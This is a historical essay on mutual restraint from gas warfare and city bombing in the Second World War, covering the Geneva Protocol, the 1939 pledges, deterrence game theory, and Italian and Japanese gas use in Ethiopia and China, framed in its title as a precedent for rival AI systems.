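# Mutual restraint from gas warfare and city bombing under threat of reprisal in the Second World War, and its value as a precedent for rival AI systems

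## The weapons, the rules and the expectations of 1939

In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all held large stocks of poison gas, but none of them used it in battle against another. Britain and Germany also began the war by keeping their bombers off each other's cities, though that restraint collapsed within a year. In both cases, each government said it would hold back for as long as its enemy did. Historians and political scientists have long asked why this worked for gas and failed for bombing. If rival AI systems become able to punish one another, the wartime record is some evidence on whether bitter enemies can hold back on such terms.

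### What gas did between 1915 and 1918

Germany was the first country to use gas in quantity. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I*, German guns fired 18,000 tear gas shells over Russian lines in January 1915, but most of the gas froze. That April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,000 cylinders and let 168 tons of chlorine drift over the French line. The French troops fled choking, leaving a gap of more than four miles. But the German infantry would not walk into its own gas, and Canadian troops closed the gap.

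Britain and France soon responded with gas. French chemists introduced phosgene, a colourless gas that damages the lungs and gives little warning. Germany later added mustard gas, which blisters the skin and eyes. German gunners fired it together with chlorine, because the irritation made men throw off their respirators and breathe in the chlorine. Mustard gas became the main chemical weapon in most stocks of the Second World War. Only Germany then had anything far more lethal, in the form of nerve agents.

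By the armistice the great powers had made almost 200,000 tons of gas, but it killed relatively few people, far fewer than artillery did. Fewer than 5 per cent of the men exposed to it died, and the British Army estimated that 70 per cent of its gas casualties recovered enough to return to duty within a few weeks. But gas frightened soldiers in a way that shells did not, because it was heavier than air and sank into the dugouts where they hid from shellfire. It could stay there, invisible, for days.

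Gas could also reach civilians, at least in principle, but both sides ruled out dropping it on towns from aircraft. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks this was probably because bombs would have scattered the gas too thinly and inaccurately, and adds that governments likely feared a reprisal as well. (A reprisal is an otherwise forbidden act committed in response to an enemy's violation, to make the enemy stop or to punish it.) Since gas attacks on cities seemed both ineffective and likely to provoke retaliation, no government had to decide which objection was decisive. Much of the evidence from the Second World War is ambiguous in the same way.

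### The Geneva Protocol: a promise not to strike first

The Hague Convention of 1899 had already banned poisons in warfare, but it did not prevent the use of gas in 1915. After the war governments tried again and came close to settling on a much weaker rule. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes a subcommittee on chemical warfare at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922. Its members believed that the only practicable limit was to forbid gas against cities and other large bodies of civilians, much as one might limit high explosives, and to let armies use it against each other. The American delegation disagreed and pressed for a complete ban.

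The treaty adopted the American version but never came into force, because France objected to its submarine rules. The choice still mattered, because "no gas at all" is a limit that both sides understand in the same way and can see being broken. A ban only on using gas against cities would have left commanders arguing over where a city began and whether the troops inside it counted.

The American wording reappeared in 1925, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The United States had proposed to ban the export of poison gas, but delegates from countries without a chemical industry saw that this would leave them unable to retaliate in kind, while producing countries kept their gas. General de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on the trade mattered far less than a ban on use. The delegates therefore wrote a separate protocol banning use, extended it to germ warfare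 at Poland's insistence, and signed it on 17 June.

The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", of similar liquids, materials and devices, and of bacteriological methods. It does not forbid developing, making or storing them. It also does not provide for verification, according to *Geneva Protocol* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American arms-control organisation. The parties agree to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders reads this as the language of a contract, meaning that if one belligerent breaks the Protocol, another party to the conflict may retaliate with the same weapons, and that a country that never joined has no protection under it.

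A list of the parties, attached to a copy of the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1925), shows that Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified it with the same two reservations. The Protocol bound them only towards other parties, and it would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies, did not observe it. Germany ratified without a reservation.

Such reservations, together with the contractual wording, turned the ban into what NTI calls "a no-first-use agreement". The Protocol forbade first use, which means being the side that starts using a weapon in a given war. It still allowed retaliation in kind, which means answering a weapon or method with the same one. The reservation set no threshold, so one minor violation could legally release the victim from the ban entirely. It also applied across alliances, so if a German ally had used gas, Britain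 would have been free to use gas against Germany.

France ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1926, the Soviet Union in 1928, Germany in 1929 and Britain in 1930. Of the great powers, only Japan and the United States had not ratified it when the war began. Japan did so in 1970 and the United States in 1975. According to the U.S. State Department's short history of the treaty, *Geneva Protocol*, the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee reported in favour of it in 1926, strong lobbying followed, and the full Senate never voted. The United States therefore had no legal duty under the treaty to keep its gas in storage during the war.

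### Bombing had only drafts

The same conferences achieved much less on air warfare. At Washington, the subcommittee on aircraft concluded that aeroplanes could not be banned from war or effectively limited in number, and it left the rules to a later meeting. A Commission of Jurists then met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 and produced the *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also covered air warfare.

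Article 24 of the Hague draft made bombing legitimate only when directed at a "military objective". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) called the rules the best thought available on the subject, but noted that they did not define aerial bombardment and that the powers behind them had not ratified them. Those powers never ratified the rules. According to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*, all the major powers criticised the draft as unrealistic.

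Later efforts also failed to produce a treaty restricting bombing. Viscount Cranborne, a British minister, compared gas and bombing in an answer recorded in Hansard, the official report of debates in Parliament (*Poison Gas and Bombing Towns*). He could point to a Protocol on gas that all the principal nations had signed, but the provision for abolishing bombing completely was in a disarmament convention of March 1933 that remained a draft. In 1938 the League's Assembly, with 49 states represented, adopted only a British-inspired resolution on principles for restricting air warfare (Hansard, 1939).

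### What people expected

The fears behind this drafting combined gas and bombing. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, warned its Assembly that poison bombs dropped from the air could bring "wholesale destruction of the civil population". By then, air-power theorists such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet were advocating chemical weapons for aerial attack. A League committee that consulted chemists and bacteriologists reported in 1924 that nobody had yet found a way to protect civilians. According to Zanders, the committee also warned that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could prepare in secret and attack without notice.

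These worries lasted through the 1930s. In December 1936, one speaker in the House of Lords assumed that countries all over the world were looking for new gases that existing masks would not stop (Hansard, 1936). The British government meanwhile prepared for gas on a scale that suggests it had little confidence in the Protocol. Around the end of 1938, Time reported the home secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, as saying that the government had distributed 38 million gas masks to the public. President Franklin Roosevelt expected that "hundreds of thousands" of innocent people would die if the belligerents bombed civilians.

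### Roosevelt's appeal and the pledges of September 1939

That forecast comes from a telegram of 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. Roosevelt (1939) used it to ask every government that might be engaged in hostilities to declare publicly that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities. He then added that each promise would depend on all opponents keeping the same rules. That condition is inconsistent with "under no circumstances", and the replies contain the same inconsistency.

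The British Embassy (1939) in Washington replied the same day, saying that Britain would confine bombing to "strictly military objectives", on the understanding that its opponents did the same. France replied, in a message that the American ambassador Bullitt (1939) cabled from Paris, that it had already given orders to the same effect and reserved the right to take any appropriate action if the enemy broke the restrictions. Hitler's answer, printed in Hansard's *War and Civilians* (1939), endorsed the request "unconditionally" but called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that opposing air forces adhere to the same rule. In a speech to the German parliament that day, Hitler had threatened an enemy who chose other methods with an answer that would "deprive him of hearing and sight", in the version printed in The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939).

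Britain and France went further in a joint declaration published on 3 September, the day they entered the war (text in Hansard, 1939). They promised to spare civilians, keep to the existing rules on submarine warfare and observe the Geneva Protocol, but reserved their freedom of action if the enemy broke any of these restrictions.

The British government's orders to its commanders were stricter than the public promise. They allowed attacks on naval, army and air force establishments, and on military stores and transport, but not on factories. They ruled out bombing a populated area in the hope of hitting a target inside it. The government acknowledged that these rules went further than any reasonable reading of international law required. It also forbade commanders to relax the limits without new instructions, "even in retaliation for" indiscriminate bombing by the enemy, so the decision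 to retaliate stayed in London.

If Britain's limit was narrower than the law, however, Britain could later widen it to include factories and railway yards without believing it had broken any rule. Germany would have had no way to tell a wider list of targets from the start of a campaign against towns. Lord Mottistone warned the House of Lords of this danger on 13 September, borrowing another peer's phrase about a "slippery slope". He described attacks that would start with a little factory in a little town, then move to a larger town, then a city, and finally the capitals of both countries.

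The two sides came closer to a bargain over gas. When the British ambassador left Berlin, he handed over a note in which Britain asked whether Germany would observe the Geneva Protocol. Germany answered through the Swiss minister in London that it would do so for the duration of the war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed the Protocol. Britain and France had attached the same condition when they ratified it. Each side now had the other's written promise to observe the same one-page text.

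The pledges on bombing were much vaguer. On 13 September Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, told the Lords that as far as he knew the German reply to Roosevelt covered only gas. He corrected this the next day, after finding Hitler's message about bombing. Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer, then asked whether the German promises applied to Poland or only to the war with Britain. Halifax, offering only a layman's reading, said he saw no such limitation in the wording. By then German headquarters had announced that it would bombard open towns in Poland. Roosevelt, who had hoped the replies would prevent such bombing, told Poland's president on 18 September that he was "deeply shocked" (*Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, 1939).

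Scholars call restraint tacit when enemies each observe a limit on condition that the other does, without a negotiated and enforced agreement. The restraint on bombing fits that description. Gas is a mixed case, because the belligerents had negotiated a treaty, but only the threat of retaliation with gas enforced it.

The German promise reassured few people in Britain. When a minister confirmed in November 1939 that it had arrived, one member of Parliament asked for more gas masks (Hansard, 1939). In March 1941, months into the German bombing of British cities, a Foreign Office minister still told the Commons that Germany "clearly" remained bound by the pledge (Hansard, 1941).

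### Three limits, three outcomes

The declaration of 3 September covered bombing, gas and submarines, with very different results. The submarine rules, which Britain and Germany had reaffirmed in the London Protocol of 1936, forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people aboard. On the first evening of the war with Britain, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* against orders, killing 112 people. By October 1939 Germany had largely stopped restricting its attacks on shipping connected with Britain's war effort, and Britain followed in the spring of 1940, as Legro (1994) recounts in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*.

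Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities, but they abandoned that restraint in 1940 and bombed cities widely in the following years. They never used gas against each other, and neither did Germany and the Soviet Union, although all three had prepared for it.

Legro points out that the comparison is useful because all three cases come from the same war, so a difference in what was at stake cannot explain why they ended differently. The presence of a treaty does not explain it either, since the limits on submarine warfare failed within weeks even though Britain and Germany had both accepted a treaty, while the limits on bombing lasted for months without one.

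## How the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint

The simplest explanation for why neither side used gas is that each expected gas in return. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) worked out when that expectation is enough to restrain two players who care only about themselves. Applying his reasoning to two enemies with gas takes a few lines of algebra, which also leave open a second possibility, that neither side would have gained by striking first and so hardly needed a threat to stop it.

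### A monthly choice

Suppose two countries at war both have poison gas. Every month each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to use it or hold back. A country gets T if only it uses gas, R if both hold back, P if both use it, and S if only the enemy uses it. Axelrod's standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Only the comparisons between them matter, so a score of 3 just means that a month of ordinary war is better than a month with gas on both sides.

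If the war lasts a single month, the two countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A country that uses gas gets 5 instead of 3 if its enemy holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its enemy uses gas too. So each country uses gas whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A longer war doesn't help if both sides know when it will end. Both use gas in the last month because nobody can retaliate afterward. Holding back in the month before can't prevent that, so both use gas in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

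Real wars have no known last month. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that the conflict goes on for another round. (Axelrod's w also allows for players who care less about later payoffs than present ones, so an impatient government acts like one that expects a short war.) Now suppose that each country follows a rule of permanent retaliation: it holds back until the enemy uses gas, and from then on uses gas every month. If neither ever strikes first, each can expect a total of

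R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

A country that strikes now gets T once and P in every later month:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Holding back is at least as good as striking when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − w) and rearranging gives the condition

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's numbers the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The first strike gains 2 points this month and loses 2 points in each later month. When w is 0.5, the expected number of later months is one, so the gain and the expected loss cancel. Counting the current month, a war with continuation probability w has an expected length of 1/(1 − w) months, so at the threshold both sides expect the war to last two months.

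That is not a demanding condition. But the 5, 3 and 1 are arbitrary, and the threshold moves a good deal when one of them changes:

| Change to one payoff | What it might stand for | Threshold for w | Expected length of war needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.50 | 2 months |
| T rises to 9 | Gas would win a decisive battle | 0.75 | 4 months |
| R falls to 2 | The war is going badly without gas | 0.75 | 4 months |
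| P rises to 2 | Good masks and shelters soften an exchange | 0.67 | 3 months |
| P falls to −3 | The enemy can gas the capital | 0.25 | 1.3 months |
| S falls to −9 | The country's own troops have no masks | 0.50 | 2 months |
| T falls to 2 | Gas would slow the attacker's own advance | Below zero | Any length |

The two countries may have different payoffs and therefore different thresholds, and restraint can last only if both countries meet their own. If R falls to P for one of them, its threshold reaches 1 and no threat of gas will deter it, because a war in which both sides use gas would be no worse for it than the war it is already fighting.

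### How both sides can lose

One objection to using this model for a war between great powers is that enemies in a total war want to win, so anything that hurts one of them should help the other. Axelrod accepts that if players care only about doing better than their opponent, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. One side's gain is then the other's loss, and attacking is the best move however long the game will continue.

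The economist Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory to war, distinguished military strength from the power to hurt. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling wrote that opposing strengths may cancel each other, but pain and grief do not. Gas on a German city would not have relieved people choking in a British one. If governments cared about that suffering, or about the disruption that came with it, both could lose from an exchange. A government that cared only about the balance of forces at the front might well have judged that the use of gas by both sides would suit it.

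Schelling added that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because a side that is already doing its worst has nothing left to threaten. On this view, a gas stockpile could be useful to its owner throughout the war even if the gas was never used.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described the agreement not to use gas as largely tacit. His *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), argued that only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce any understanding about gas. In his view, the Geneva Protocol supplied terms that both sides could keep if they chose to, but did not itself explain the restraint. This fits the treaty's contractual wording and the reservations attached to it, though Schelling offered it as an interpretation and did not support it with documents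 from the war.

### When nobody gains by striking first

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, a country does worse by using gas when its enemy is holding back, because T is 2 and R is still 3. An army that expects gas to hinder its own operations may prefer a war without it, even if the enemy could never retaliate.

Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. If the enemy uses gas, using it too still earns 1 instead of 0, and if the enemy holds back, holding back too earns 3 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt or an assurance game. Each country will hold back if it is confident that the other will, even without the threat of a long gas war.

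Whether a country should hold back depends on how likely the enemy is to use gas. Let p be the chance that the enemy uses it this month. Taking the month on its own, holding back gives an average payoff of 3(1 − p) and using gas gives 2(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better as long as p is below one half. Now let S, the payoff from holding back while the enemy uses gas, fall from 0 to −9, because the troops have no masks or the enemy's first blow would be devastating. Holding back is then better only if p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. S therefore has a large effect on this threshold, although it had none on the threshold for deterrence. Two countries that would both rather avoid gas could still use it because each feared being attacked first.

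Restraint can therefore hold in two ways. Deterrence makes the other side expect to lose more than it gains from the act, and is needed when T is above R. Assurance persuades the other side that no attack is coming, and can be enough by itself when T is below R.

A deterrent threat also needs some assurance. Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step works only if that person believes stopping will prevent the shot. An enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. A government that builds up its gas stocks and talks loudly about using them might therefore strengthen deterrence while weakening assurance.

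The pledges of September 1939 were meant to both reassure and threaten. Germany's promise to observe the Geneva Protocol was an assurance, and the condition attached to it was a threat. The wording doesn't show which of them mattered to the British government, or whether either did.

### Reciprocity in the trenches

Axelrod is better known for his work on a milder rule than permanent retaliation, called Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the 14 entries and won. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entrants, who all knew the result of the first.

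Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four properties: it never starts a conflict, it retaliates, it forgives afterwards, and other players can easily understand it. But milder retaliation sustains restraint only if future rounds matter more to the players. With the standard payoffs, Tit for Tat is stable only if w, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is at least 0.67. At lower values, a player does better by alternating between attack and restraint.

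Axelrod took his wartime evidence from the Western Front of 1914–1918, where British and German infantry in many quiet sectors avoided hurting each other as long as the other side did the same. Using a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, which drew on soldiers' diaries and letters, Axelrod treated each pair of opposing battalions as players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Killing enemy soldiers today would help a battalion survive if its generals ordered a major attack, so attacking a restrained enemy was better for the battalion than mutual restraint (T > R). But if both sides shot to kill, both suffered for little relative gain, so mutual restraint was better than mutual killing (R > P). The same units also faced each other for long enough that the threat of retaliation mattered.

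German snipers showed the British what they could do if they wanted to by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Soldiers often retaliated two or three times over when the other side broke a truce. In Axelrod's account, raids ended the truces. Headquarters had struggled to check whether men were really aiming at the enemy, but a raid on an enemy trench produced either prisoners or casualties, which nobody could fake.

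The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Axelrod got the payoffs wrong. Gelman's *Methodology as ideology* (2008) argues that soldiers who held their fire immediately reduced their own risk, so they were not tempted to shoot. Gelman later wrote on the political science site Good Authority that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get them to shoot. The same post credits *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), Joanne Gowa's review of Axelrod's book, with making the point much earlier. If Gelman and Gowa are right, the payoff for attacking a restrained enemy (T) was below the payoff for mutual restraint (R) in the trenches, and the truces are poor evidence that the threat of future retaliation can overcome a real temptation to attack.

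Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, point out that two sides that both play Tit for Tat should never break a truce, but soldiers often did. Most of the front had no truce. Citing Ashworth, Northcott and Alexandrova say truces held about a quarter of the time, while Axelrod cites the same five pages for about a third of British tours in the trenches. With either figure, the model does not explain why some sectors had truces and most did not. Ashworth attributes the difference largely to the attitudes and incentives of elite and ordinary units. Northcott and Alexandrova also report that later computer simulations have not reproduced Tit for Tat's superiority.

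These are good objections to Axelrod's history. They don't affect the threshold, which is just algebra, but they are a reason not to assume that a real war has the payoffs the algebra needs. The trenches are also a doubtful precedent for gas because small units made the truces in disobedience to their generals, while governments and high commands made the decisions about gas. Axelrod himself says that at the national level the First World War came close to a contest in which one side's losses were the other's gains.

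### Why non-use proves so little

Both sides had gas and threatened to retaliate with it, and neither used it. This does little to show that the threats worked, because several other explanations also make non-use likely. Gas would have gone unused if T was below R and each side merely trusted the other to hold back. The same is true if gas was so useless that a country preferred not to use it even after an enemy attack, or if officers disliked gas and never put a serious plan in front of anyone who could approve it.

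Northcott and Alexandrova make a similar complaint about Axelrod's account of the trenches. He showed that many details were consistent with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they reply that the details are presumably also consistent with the law of gravity, which does not explain them.

To judge whether a threat caused a government's restraint, we need to know what the government would have done without it. In a footnote, Schelling takes up a distinction drawn by the political scientist J. David Singer, who asked whether the target of a threat was likely to keep abstaining anyway. If it was, the threat may have reinforced its restraint but did not produce it.

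Nobody can rerun the war without the threats, so the evidence that they caused restraint has to be indirect. The best evidence would be a record showing that someone with the power to order gas attacks saw a real advantage in them but decided against them because he expected retaliation. A general's postwar statement that he had feared retaliation is weaker, since it may leave out other reasons or describe a decision that nobody made. Comparing how a government treated different enemies also helps. If it used gas on an enemy that could not retaliate but withheld it from one that could, general distaste for the weapon becomes a less convincing explanation.

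### Six conditions to test

Under the model, six conditions also seem necessary for retaliation to restrain an enemy who is tempted to strike. Any of them could turn out to be wrong, and saying in advance what would count against each is more useful than collecting examples that fit. If T was below R, the ability to retaliate and the length of the war matter much less, but beliefs about the enemy and a recognisable limit still matter.

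The victim needs the **ability to retaliate**. If it has no gas, or no means of delivering it, the attacker gets T every month instead of falling to P, so no continuation probability makes R the better choice. Delay also weakens deterrence. If retaliation takes k months to arrive, the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With w at 0.9 and the standard payoffs, a victim that needs six months to answer can still deter an attack, but one that needs seven cannot. Evidence that countries were just as restrained toward enemies who could not answer in kind would count against this condition.

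Deterrence requires **credible intent** as well as the weapon. Once an enemy has struck, retaliating makes sense for the victim only if P is better than S. A country whose own cities are very exposed might prefer to absorb a limited gas attack than to start a full exchange, and an enemy might guess this. If the attacker believes the probability that the victim will ever retaliate is q, the condition for restraint becomes q × w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At w = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, q has to be at least 56 per cent. If a government dismissed a threat as bluff and still held back, or behaved the same way whether or not anyone had threatened it, that would suggest the threat did not cause its restraint.

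Both calculations depend on beliefs about the enemy, which may be false. A government can hold back because it fears a weapon that its enemy does not have, and a stockpile has no deterrent effect if the enemy does not know about it. If a government sharply revised its estimate of the enemy's gas weapons but kept the same policy, that would suggest its beliefs about retaliation had little effect on it.

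Each side must also **expect a future long enough for retaliation to matter**. A government that expects to lose within weeks has little time left in which to suffer retaliation. If such a government still had usable gas, saw some advantage in using it and did not use it, that would be evidence that this condition is not necessary for restraint.

In the model, a country either uses gas or does not. Real commanders have many options in between, so enemies need a clear limit, such as "no gas at all". Vague limits that lasted would be evidence against this, as would clear limits that quickly broke. The submarine rules are some evidence against it, since they were fairly clear on paper and failed within weeks.

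Finally, restraint depends on some **tolerance of mistakes**. Under permanent retaliation, a single stray bomb ends restraint for the rest of the war if the victim thinks it was deliberate. More forgiving rules can tolerate some error. When Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the other player's last move, Tit for Tat still won. Tolerance of mistakes would look less important if restraint survived after a government blamed the enemy for an accident and struck back, or if restraint collapsed through deliberate decisions unrelated to accidents.

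## Gas and germ weapons against opponents who could not answer in kind

A country whose enemy has no gas need not fear a gas attack in return, so in Axelrod's model even the prospect of a long war will not restrain it if gas offers an advantage. Italy was in that position in Ethiopia in 1935, and so was Japan in China from 1937. Both used gas, and Japan also used germ weapons.

### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–1936

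Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 with about 110,000 soldiers, supported by tanks and some 300 aircraft. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, put the Ethiopian forces at about 800,000, most of them armed with traditional weapons such as spears. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, which Ethiopia had joined only two weeks earlier, and neither seems to have attached a reservation.

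Italy did not use gas straight away. Grip and Hart date the first reliable reports of its use to December, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive had cut some Italian supply lines. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Second Italo-Ethiopian War*, a frustrated Mussolini authorised mustard gas and the Italian air force dropped 330 tons. American military intelligence, using British War Office information, later counted 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 bombs filled with an arsenic-based irritant. That count excludes mustard gas sprayed from aircraft, so it can't be used to check the tonnage.

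The casualty figures are much less reliable. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, while the emperor, Haile Selassie, said that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. These claims conflict, and Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will establish accurate numbers. They are more confident that gas helped to turn the fighting in Italy's favour. Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals, so mustard gas easily reached their skin. The Italians used it to protect their supply routes and to disrupt and demoralise Ethiopian troops.

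Ethiopia had protested to the League of Nations by the end of December. Haile Selassie addressed the League's Assembly on 30 June 1936, after he had fled the country, and described aircraft spraying "a fine, death-dealing rain" on people, cattle, rivers and fields. He accused the League of breaking Article 16 of its Covenant, which treated an unlawful war against one member as a war against all. League members had responded to the invasion with limited trade sanctions that did not cover oil. They added no penalty for the use of gas, and lifted the sanctions in July. Grip and Hart point out that the League decided by consensus and that Britain and France still saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany.

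Italy also argued that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for war crimes, and accused Ethiopian troops of using expanding bullets and attacking non-combatants. But if a government may answer any alleged crime with gas, the ban offers little protection to a country that cannot retaliate. Italian forces also made some captured foreign medical staff sign statements denying that gas had been used. In 1996, Italy officially admitted that it had used gas.

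### Japan in China, 1937–1945

Japan used gas for much longer, but the record has large gaps because the army destroyed its papers after the defeat. Japanese historians, above all Yoshimi Yoshiaki and Awaya Kentarō, uncovered much of what survives. The army named its agents by colour. "Red" caused violent sneezing and nausea, and "yellow" was mustard gas or lewisite, both blistering agents. According to Yoshimi and Awaya, Japanese troops used tear gas sporadically in 1937, red on a large scale from early 1938 and yellow from the middle of 1939. They may have used yellow earlier, since a British doctor's report on 19 sick Chinese soldiers persuaded American officials that Japan had apparently used mustard gas on the Yangtze in July 1938.

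Japan's orders to use gas in China came from the highest level. On 13 May 1939, Imperial Headquarters directed field units to "employ special material yellow" and study its value in operations, according to Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. The directive's text was found in microfilmed army papers, but the original is missing from the Tokyo institute that holds them. Japanese historians generally agree that Emperor Hirohito knew of and approved such directives. In July 1940 he approved a request to let the army commander in southern China use gas, the historian Herbert Bix writes in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005).

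Many Japanese field commanders had at first opposed using gas because they thought it was demeaning and worried that their troops would come to depend on it. According to Wakabayashi, that reluctance had gone by the spring of 1938 because Chinese resistance was so strong. The officers' distaste lasted only months once gas became useful against an opponent who could not reply in kind.

Two actions show how useful gas was to the Japanese army. In July 1939 a mortar battalion fired 231 red and 48 yellow shells in the mountains of Shanxi, and its report praised the "very good effects" of the yellow ones, according to Shine, a Shanghai news site. The historian Matsuno Seiya found the report. The Japan Times' *Detailed report documents Japan's use of nerve agents in Second Sino-Japanese War* (2019) calls it the first known report in which the army itself described its gas attacks in detail. Despite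 the headline, the shells held sneezing and blistering agents, not nerve agents. In October 1941 Chinese troops broke through the Japanese strong points around Ichang, and the defenders shelled them with gas. Awaya and Yoshimi conclude that only the gas prevented a disastrous defeat.

Estimates of Japan's total gas use in China have risen over time. The Chinese Nationalist government calculated in 1946 that Japan had used gas 1,312 times. Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* gives the government's casualty figure as 36,968, but American lawyers preparing for the Tokyo war crimes trial wrote 26,968, including 2,086 deaths, so one of the totals is probably a copying error. Yoshimi and Matsuno count 375 authorised uses in the battle of Wuhan alone, between August and October 1938.

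The highest count in Wakabayashi's survey is by Chi Hsüeh-jen, whose history of chemical warfare the Chinese army published in 1991:

| Chi's count for 1937–1945 | Gas attacks | Casualties | Casualties per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops, mostly Nationalist | 1,668 | about 47,000 | 28 |
| Communist guerrillas and civilians | 423 | about 33,000 | 78 |
| Total | 2,091 | about 80,000 | 38 |

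China had reason to want a high figure, because it was pressing Japan to remove about two million gas shells and canisters left in China. But Chi also used Japanese sources, and Awaya judged the book "highly reliable". In November 1941 Brigadier General Sherman Miles of American intelligence reported that the Chinese had announced 876 gas attacks, a number he could not check, and that the evidence was conclusive in only a few cases.

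Chi could identify the agent in 671 attacks, and the Japanese used mustard gas or another lethal agent in only 125 of them. This doesn't show much restraint, because, as Awaya explains, troops often used irritants to disable Chinese soldiers for long enough to kill them with bayonets, swords or bullets. The victims had almost no protection, and some made masks by wrapping powdered charcoal or pebbles in cloth.

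China complained to the League in 1937 and 1938, with as little effect as Ethiopia had. Miles's file went to President Roosevelt and the heads of the American armed forces, and Wakabayashi found remarkably little concern for the Chinese in it. The Chinese government lacked the power to retaliate, so in 1942 it asked the United States to threaten Japan on its behalf. Welles recorded the request in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)*, and Roosevelt publicly made the threat that June. After the war, the Tokyo trial held nobody responsible for the gas attacks.

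### Unit 731

Unit 731 was the Japanese army's germ-warfare organisation in Manchuria, led by General Ishii Shirō. It experimented on prisoners and prepared plague and other diseases for attacks on Chinese towns, including the port of Ningbo in 1940. Bix dates the use of germ weapons in China to 1940–1942. He believes Hirohito sanctioned their use, but concedes that no surviving document directly links the emperor to it.

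The death toll from germ weapons is even less certain than the toll from gas. In 1942 China told its allies that Japan had attacked four cities with plague and killed hundreds of people. Some later estimates for the whole campaign run from 200,000 to 500,000. Ishii meant the outbreaks to look natural, which partly explains the uncertainty. British and American specialists dismissed the Chinese report during the war. An American lawyer who investigated in 1946 interviewed doctors who had reported the plague but found none who had seen the attacks. American occupation officials then gave the unit's leaders immunity from prosecution in exchange for their research.

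China could not have replied in kind, whether or not it recognized a germ attack. But disguising germ attacks as natural outbreaks would also weaken deterrence between equals, because no government retaliates for what it believes is an ordinary epidemic.

### Japan's restraint towards the United States

Japan behaved differently towards enemies that had gas of their own. In July 1941, when the army moved into southern French Indochina, its chief of staff, Sugiyama, forbade the use of gas. Bix infers that the high command was worried about Western countries that could retaliate in kind. The timing supports his inference, since the order came nearly a year before Roosevelt's warning and only a year after Hirohito had approved gas for southern China. But the French authorities had agreed to the occupation, so the troops had little reason to use gas there.

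Later evidence supports this. The US State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* lists letters from early 1944 in which the Vatican's representative in Washington passed on a Japanese promise not to use gas if the United States also refrained. In February 1945, after touring intelligence agencies, Brunskill and Davidson-Pratt (1945) reported to the British government a general view that Japan was extremely unlikely to start using gas and that it feared the Allies would.

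Tojo Hideki, Japan's prime minister for most of the war, told an American interrogator in 1946 that he had always thought gas warfare would put Japan at a disadvantage because American industry was so strong. In the same interview he denied that Japan had used anything worse than sneezing gas, tear gas and smoke in China, which is very hard to believe given the directive of May 1939. Having made that denial, he needed a reason why Japan had held back, so his explanation is weak evidence.

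Treaty law does not explain the contrast. Italy used gas on Ethiopia even though both were bound by the Geneva Protocol. Japan and the United States had not ratified it, yet they did not use gas on each other.

Japan's restraint towards the Western Allies was not complete. British troops reported isolated Japanese uses of gas, but Britain chose not to retaliate. Japan also reportedly sent germ weapons by submarine to help defend Saipan in 1944, but the submarine sank on the way. Tojo is said to have rejected a plan to send disease to America by balloon because he feared retaliation in kind. If both stories are true, fear of retaliation protected the American mainland better than it protected American soldiers.

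### Weak opponents who were not gassed

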